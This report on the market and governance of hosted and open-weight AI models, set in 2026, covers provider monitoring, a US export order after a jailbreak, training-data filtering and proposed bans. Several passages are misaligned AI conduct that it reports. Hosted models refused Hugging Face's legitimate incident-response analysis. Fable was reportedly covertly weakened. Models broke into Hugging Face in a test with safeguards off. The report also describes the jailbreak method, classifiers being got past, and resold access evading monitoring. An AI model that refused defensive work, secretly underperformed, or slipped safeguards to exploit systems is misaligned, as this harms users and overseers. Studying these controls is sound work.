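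Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj's argument about infrastructure suggests the opposite, that a few companies can keep charging a premium. The buyer's calculation supports a premium as long as open-weight models often fail some expensive tasks. The case for a premium would no longer hold if progress at the frontier slowed and open-weight models caught up, or if buyers learned to catch failures cheaply and sent only the hardest tasks to hosted models. Even then, the owners of chips and data centres could do well, because open-weight models also need that infrastructure to run.

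Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss make a third forecast, that competition will move from models to applications and the personal data they hold. They expect open protocols to connect these applications to models that may well be closed. They think protocols alone won't keep the market competitive, since Google became the leading provider of both email and browsers even though email and the web run on open protocols. They therefore want the largest platforms to give approved developers free access to a user's data, with the user's consent. They base this proposal on the European law that makes banks share account data with licensed financial firms. They also want AI memories that people can take from one service to another.

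The first half of this forecast has already come true, since the leading hosted developers support MCP. It is much less certain that user data will become portable. Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts that the companies with the most data will resist portability, and the restrictions at Slack and Notion suggest that they will. If they succeed, people could choose freely among models and still find it hard to leave the assistant that holds their history.

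Finally, governments could close the market by restricting either open weights in general or models from certain countries. In July 2026, a group of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations opposed to such restrictions signed a letter, published by Microsoft, urging American policymakers to support open weights. According to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, the signatories argued that outside scrutiny makes open models more secure and that closed models create concentrated points of failure. Several signatories also had a financial interest, because cloud companies earn money from running open-weight models.

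According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. Restrictions on Chinese AI companies remained possible in December. These could greatly affect the American market, because Chinese companies make most of the open-weight models in use. A ban could stop American companies from hosting new Chinese models, and it would make Ergo and other American open-weight models more attractive. It could not remove copies that people had already downloaded, though those would gradually fall behind newer models. Restrictions would become more likely if there were a serious incident involving an open-weight model, or if the Chinese government decided to keep its companies' best models in China.

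The evidence available at the end of 2026 best supports a mixed market. In that market, hosted models still do the most demanding work and earn most of the revenue, open-weight models handle a large and growing volume of routine work, and open protocols connect both to the same tools. The protocols are the most certain part of this forecast, because they are cheap to maintain and the main companies already use them. The open-weight share is the least certain, because it depends on perhaps a dozen companies, most of the important ones in China, each of which decides every few months whether to publish another expensive model.

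## Deployed controls: what happened when hosted models were monitored, restricted and switched off

If the most demanding work stays on hosted models, the requests for it will keep going to providers, who already check requests, refuse some and close accounts. In June 2026, a US government order also led one provider to withdraw its two newest models from every customer within hours.

### What a provider can do with a request

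Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company controls Claude Fable 5, a model it released that June. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation as it happens and block requests or answers that look like help with a cyberattack. The user then gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can search past activity for patterns of misuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said this rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

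Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a looser setting would let more harmful ones through. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

An invented example shows why so many ordinary users run into such filters. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in a hundred is harmful.

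A provider can also warn a customer, or suspend or close the customer's account. It can check customers' identities. In April 2026 Anthropic was introducing identity checks for "a few use cases", according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. A provider can also restrict a model to customers it has chosen.

A provider can even weaken a hosted model without telling anyone, a risk that people running a downloaded model don't face. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had placed covert limits on some of Fable's capabilities, then backed down when AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

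### What the misuse reports count

Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans. For the following six months, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* quotes company figures of 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025.

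These totals go up when there is more abuse, but also when detection improves or the company becomes stricter, so they can't show whether misuse is growing. They also count accounts, and one person can open several. Reversals are a poor measure of mistaken bans. Anthropic reversed only about one ban in 850 in late 2025, but someone banned by mistake may open another account or go to a competitor instead of appealing.

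OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts in under two years. OpenAI found that the people behind them mostly used AI to speed up familiar schemes and did not gain new ways to attack. This is only partly reassuring, because the most skilled users may be the ones OpenAI hasn't caught.

Later cases show that one provider may see only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people who used different companies' models for different parts of their work. In June 2026 OpenAI banned accounts, probably from China, that had produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) says the account users connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting a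 Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian gang that used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams. OpenAI began investigating the gang after a tip from WhatsApp. A gang that split its requests among several models, and that WhatsApp never noticed, might not appear in any of these reports.

### Fable and Mythos go offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software. Claude Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied and went to the general public. The US government, the UK's AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models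 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt a model past its safeguards. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect at once, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

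Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that requests also arrive through the API from customers' internal tools and automated agents. A passport check at login would therefore not have been enough. For example, a Canadian employee may be reading answers requested through an American bank's account.

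When CompuServe blocked newsgroups for all its users in 1995, Germans could still read them elsewhere. But Anthropic's customers had no other way to get Fable and Mythos, because the models ran only on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made it in public. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other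 countries of concern would use the models.

According to Anthropic, the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In its first statement, the company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

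Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake. If the comparisons are right, though, the order did little to keep this particular ability from Chinese or Russian intelligence, which could have used Kimi. The government still had some reason to worry about the next jailbreak. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, and Anthropic admits that somebody will probably get past them eventually.

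Three days after the order, Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the facts too unclear to settle. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. All this made the official explanation harder to trust, though it does not prove that the order was a punishment.

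The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

1. How far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do.
2. How many kinds of attack it makes possible.
3. How little effort an attacker needs to make use of it.
4. How easily other people can find or obtain it.

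The first criterion is close to Kraakman's condition about market alternatives. The Amazon jailbreak would score very low on it if Anthropic's tests are right, so other companies and the government have good reason to check the scoring themselves.

### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company in California reveals controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France. The Commerce Department can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

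According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. A 2018 law lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation lets it act against the risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Neither provision says plainly that typing a question into a chatbot is an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling:

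| What counts as the export | Whom the control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign employees | Ordinary users never receive the weights, so it would not affect them |
| Dangerous answers, such as those that help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain such answers | It justifies a total ban only if the filters don't work |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The law has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

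Lutnick's order took the broadest of these positions. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised, in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not adequately cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

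The government's best defence is that it had to bar all foreign use because it couldn't trust Anthropic's filters to stop dangerous answers. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but thinks the argument depends on whether the filters could be trusted, which is disputed. Rozenshtein also argues that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic does not object to the power itself. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

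### From nationality to a list of organisations

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. There were more than 100 of them, all American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model. Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On the same day OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners approved by the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

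This arrangement was practical because it no longer depended on nationality. Anthropic could match its business accounts against a list of organisations without needing to know the nationalities of their employees.

The Commerce Department withdrew all controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, look for security problems itself and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and supply computing power for their research. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Some foreign organisations that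 had been using Mythos were still waiting for permission.

The order was very effective at stopping people from using the models, since it took only one letter to one company and no customer had a copy to fall back on. But that evening Anthropic could only turn the models off for everyone, including the organisations it had vetted to use Mythos for defence. Choosing among users took another two weeks of negotiation. An official with a worse reason could use the same power, and Bove notes that this risk hung over Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

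### Choosing customers in advance

Anthropic had already shown that a provider can choose who uses a model if it restricts access from the start. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that let 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

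Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. People still had to confirm each flaw, report it and write a fix before the discovery protected anyone, and that work was now slower than finding the flaws.

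Selective access therefore gives defenders a temporary head start, and only those granted access benefit from it. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability held for Mythos Preview, people could download a model with similar abilities between August and November 2026. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October it opened three levels of access that security teams can apply for. In September, OpenAI similarly limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

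### Withholding a discovery

A company can also restrict access to what it has learned from a model. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, limited access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

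Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and another on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company apparently decides how much to publish based on how much damage a reader could do with it.

Secrecy caused alarm even before anyone knew whether it would work. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire rumours that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The companies replied that there was no immediate threat and urged everyone to move to newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses.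 They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

The restriction can provide time for that work but probably not much more. The weaknesses are mathematical, so another laboratory can find them without stealing anything from Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies acknowledged this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

### Resold access and distillation

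Identity checks alone won't stop a customer with an approved account from reselling access to someone the provider would have turned away. The provider may still see only the original customer's name, though it can look for unusual activity.

A competitor can also use a hosted model's answers to train its own model, a process called distillation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, which did very well in independent evaluations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible.

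*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. It also reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, thought people were overstating the effect of distillation and that changes in how companies train models were making it less important.

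Moonshot could have distilled American models on a large scale without getting most of K3's abilities from them. Kratsios's account of the scale, if right, means that providers' monitoring failed to prevent much unwanted use. If Ball and Lambert are right about distillation's effect, better monitoring would protect the providers' property but would not keep open-weight models far behind.

### Hugging Face and the refused investigation

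In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI model weights. It stole credentials and moved through several groups of the company's machines over a weekend. The security team wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first sent the log to hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

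The team then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic had tightened Fable's filter about two weeks earlier to satisfy the government, though the refusals may be unrelated.

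In June, Sacks had faulted Anthropic for leaving a gap in its safeguards, but he now complained that guardrails had "impaired defensive security". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as seeing no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. His argument is strong for reading logs of past attacks, but weaker for finding new flaws, because the best hosted models are still months ahead at that task and a refusal can delay an attacker. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

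OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers it uses for customers. Filters on customers' requests don't protect against what a provider does with a model internally.

OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Such vetting can reduce wrongful refusals, but only for organisations that apply before they need help. Hugging Face advised other companies to check a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

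## Experiments and release decisions: what can be controlled once a model can be downloaded

Hugging Face could turn to GLM 5.2 in an emergency because Z.ai, the model's developer, could not take it back. For the same reason, a dangerous open-weight model is hard to control. Z.ai could delete GLM's weights from its own page, but copies already downloaded would keep working, and Z.ai would have no record of how people used them.

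A developer also cannot repair those copies. Anthropic responded to the Amazon jailbreak by putting a new classifier in front of Fable for every customer at once. An open-weight developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it. Makers of ordinary software also rely on users to install updates, but most users want security updates because the flaws put them at risk. Someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a version that refuses. Developers can train a model to refuse before they publish it, but people with the weights can remove this safeguard.

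A developer's most important decisions therefore come before release. Moonshot usually leaves a short interval between announcing a model and publishing its weights. It announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, ran the model on its own service, and promised the weights by 27 July, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). It published the weights of K3.1 Pro 12 days after announcing the model. Until the weights are out, the company can withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

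### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how far a developer could get by leaving a subject out of the training data. They chose biology related to biological weapons, using fairly harmless material as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which the team had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents passed at this stage.
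2. A small AI classifier examined the remaining documents and judged their meaning, so that a harmless page mentioning pathogens could stay in.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For another, the team removed everything the blocklist had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. For a third, it used the classifier to let harmless science back in during the last stage of training.

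A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test for this kind of knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which a model had to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

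The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards the team had added after training. Ordinary further training, such as a business might do to adapt a model, did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid the added safeguards.

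This is a strong result for such a cheap method, but O'Brien and colleagues note that 300 million tokens is not many. They expect good teaching material to be harder for an attacker to get, since the documents and questions behind the test cost more than $200,000 to produce. They don't know how much this would hinder someone with real expertise.

The filtered models also did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A model with a web search tool could therefore recover some of the missing knowledge, though a person who can find the passage can also read it. Adding other safeguards helped, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried. The tests measured recall of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon.

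More recent experiments suggest that developers can do better than filtering alone. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with work against the unwanted knowledge during training, and tested this on medical knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical text as a model that had only been filtered. Both *DETER* and *Deep Ignorance* used small models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

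Filtering training data may work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more for the larger models. But nobody has shown that this continues up to the size of K3. Developers of specialised biology models are filtering anyway. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the DNA model's training data before anyone had tested how durable the effect would be.

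### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model is unlikely to work out the details of an obscure laboratory technique if it has never read about them. Filtering works less well against rudeness, which almost any model can learn from ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier attempts to remove toxic text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

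Hacking ability is also hard to prevent by filtering training data. To find a security flaw, a model has to understand what a program does and where it might go wrong, just as a good programmer does. A developer could delete every article about break-ins and still train a model that is good at hacking, using only ordinary code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an unsolved problem for filtering, and mentions research in which one filter proved ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Even for narrower subjects, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the remaining data.

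### Moonshot trims Kimi's hacking skills

Moonshot ran into this overlap in 2026 while training K3.1 Pro, when it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general data it used midway through training, and to security exercises among the tasks the model later practised on. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

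The company then gave its models recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how often they could write a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
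| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. An attacker with a list of possible targets would hardly notice the difference. Moonshot started filtering late, since it built K3.1 Pro on K3, which had already learned from its own training data. A developer that filtered from the beginning might achieve more, but it would probably also have to give up more programming ability, and a company that sells a coding model has little reason to do that.

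The cuts don't seem to have hurt K3.1 Pro's performance much. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Other developers would therefore find it hard to argue that a similar step would weaken their models too much.

Moonshot says it does not want open-weight models to push the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is weaker than hosted models that have been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight model, but the published version does not. The cuts may have kept Moonshot from giving attackers a better model than they could already download. But Moonshot's principle allows more dangerous open-weight models each time a company releases a more dangerous hosted one. If every open-weight developer followed it, downloadable hacking ability could keep rising indefinitely,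 a few months behind the frontier.

Outsiders can test the published weights, but only Moonshot has the uncut version, so nobody else can check how much difference the cuts made. There is better evidence that refusals alone would not have been enough. American and British government institutes tested the earlier K3, and NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

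### What the attacks in Britain show

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were misusing software that security teams had built for practice attacks, along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

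The NCSC named open models and resellers together and gave no separate figures, so some of the attacks may have used resold access to hosted models without the providers noticing. The agency also wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had similarly said that AI let people find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale but had not invented new kinds of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

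This is good evidence that AI is making attacks cheaper and faster, but it does not show how many of them would have happened if nobody had published model weights. To find out, investigators would have to identify the model behind each attack, which is especially hard when the attacker runs the model privately.

### Sites that host the weights

After a model is released, the site that hosts it can still stop distributing it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. Many were user-modified versions of other models, so taking down a popular model would also mean finding the versions derived from it, some of them under other names. Anyone who already had a copy could upload it elsewhere.

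Hugging Face doesn't have the control over people's computers that Apple had over iPhones, because people can download files from anywhere. Removing a model from the site would mostly deter casual users, while a criminal who wants that particular model would probably look for it elsewhere.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face could do more by checking powerful new models before offering them, while few copies exist. But this depends on the developer's cooperation, because a company can publish the files on its own website instead.

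### Inference providers and businesses

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act on misuse. For the biggest open-weight models, which need expensive hardware, those companies are often inference providers.

A careful provider mostly loses business to careless ones, because customers can take a refused request to another provider of the same model. A law could require all providers within a country to screen requests, and a developer could require screening in its licence. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published K3 under a restrictive licence, and Amazon's terms for Ergo already single out large companies that resell it. Such terms work best against identifiable companies with customers and money to lose, which describes most serious inference providers.

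Laws can also be enforced against businesses that use open-weight models. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, notes that inference providers may offer contractual protection and established security controls, though their customers then have to manage a supplier and protect the data they send to it. A regulator can ask a bank which model it uses and tell it to stop, but banks are seldom the users people worry about.

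Employers can't fully control which AI tools their staff use either. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey partly measured suspicion and wasn't specific to open-weight models, so it is weak evidence about them, but it casts doubt on whether banning a model would stop people from using it.

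### Washington threatens the developers

In July 2026, American officials raised the possibility of restricting the developers themselves. Uren reports that, alongside the distillation accusations against Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Bessent said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to anyone on the Entity List. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories the year before.

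These measures could hurt a developer without affecting copies already downloaded. They could cut off Moonshot's supplies or its American customers, making its next model harder to fund. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that US officials accepted they could not realistically remove or block models that people had downloaded and were running themselves.

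Much of the AI industry objected in an open letter that Nvidia organized. According to ComplexDiscovery, the signatories urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but soon did, and the list grew to 77 names. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* later put it at more than 230. Nvidia had a financial interest because it sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and the number of signatures is better evidence of commercial interests than of safety.

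Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never supported a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". Amodei instead wanted three measures:

1. Controls on exports of powerful AI chips.
2. Action against large-scale distillation.
3. Mandatory safety testing for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

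Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that these measures would ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Masnick also considered it hypocritical of AI companies to call distillation theft after training their own models on other people's work. Anthropic's training data included pirated books, for which the company paid a large settlement. Masnick argued that American restrictions would only ensure that developers around the world built on Chinese models. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, likewise argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

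The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but testing may still be a good idea. People who don't sell hosted models have called for it too. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. Tech Policy Press published a similar view, that a ban would be "a terrible idea" but that open-weight developers should have to reduce their models' risks.

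The same test would be harder for an open-weight developer to pass than for the provider of a hosted model. If a hosted model fails, its provider can add a filter, restrict access to approved customers, and take the test again. An open-weight developer has to pass with the weights alone, and a realistic tester would assume that somebody will remove the refusals. The developer might pass a biology test by filtering the training data, but for hacking, Moonshot's experience suggests that it might have to make the whole model less capable or not publish it. Masnick's complaint is therefore most convincing for the most capable models. Whether that is a reason to abandon testing depends on how much harm those models could do, which the tests are meant to measure.

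### What a ban would have to cover

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on which activity a law would prohibit:

| Banned activity | Whom the law could reach | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers in that country | Publication abroad |
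| Hosting weights | Sites such as Hugging Face | Sharing through foreign sites and between individuals |
| Selling access to a model | Inference providers and cloud companies | Private use on a person's own machines |
| Using a model | Businesses that regulators can inspect | Use by people willing to break the law |

A law covering all four would seriously damage the legal market for open-weight models and cut some of the income that pays for new ones. It would do much less to stop a criminal from using one that has already been released. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards providers and private machines that nobody monitors. This seems likely for people who already want to avoid oversight, but is less clear for ordinary companies, many of which would buy a hosted model.

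Export controls leave even less room for open publication. Anyone anywhere can download a public file, so a developer could comply only by checking who each recipient is. According to Just Security, such checks would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. That favours controlling what developers need to build a model, such as advanced chips, over controlling the finished file.

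American courts might also strike down a requirement to get permission before publishing model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. A loose precedent comes from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that restricted the publication of encryption software. A panel of appeals judges sided with him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court reached a final decision. The free-speech argument is harder to make for weights than for source code, because people can read code but not a file of several trillion numbers.

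An American or Chinese restriction would also affect other countries. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses the possible end of open releases as a matter of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign companies. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. A government that cannot train its own model can download an open-weight one and adapt it. If new releases stopped, it would have to keep using an ageing model or send its data to a foreign provider.

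### Beijing's part in the decision

The future supply of open-weight models may depend more on China than on the United States. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Until then, publishing model weights had suited both Chinese companies and the government. A product director at Z.ai said in 2025 that openness helped Chinese models gain acceptance abroad, and the government promoted AI as a benefit to all humanity.

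Uren expects this to change, because Chinese officials are unlikely to be comfortable for long with letting anyone download powerful hacking tools. That is a reasonable guess about their motives, but a restriction would also give up the influence China gains when people around the world build on its models. Beijing could enforce a restriction more easily than Washington, because it can tell Chinese companies not to publish, while Washington can only punish them afterwards.

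By early December 2026, the threats had not led to a ban on open-weight models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the same day Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were asking whether a ban was possible. Amazon, which was absent from the industry letter in July, published Ergo four weeks later.

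## Engineering estimates: whether chips and cloud services can serve as the point of control

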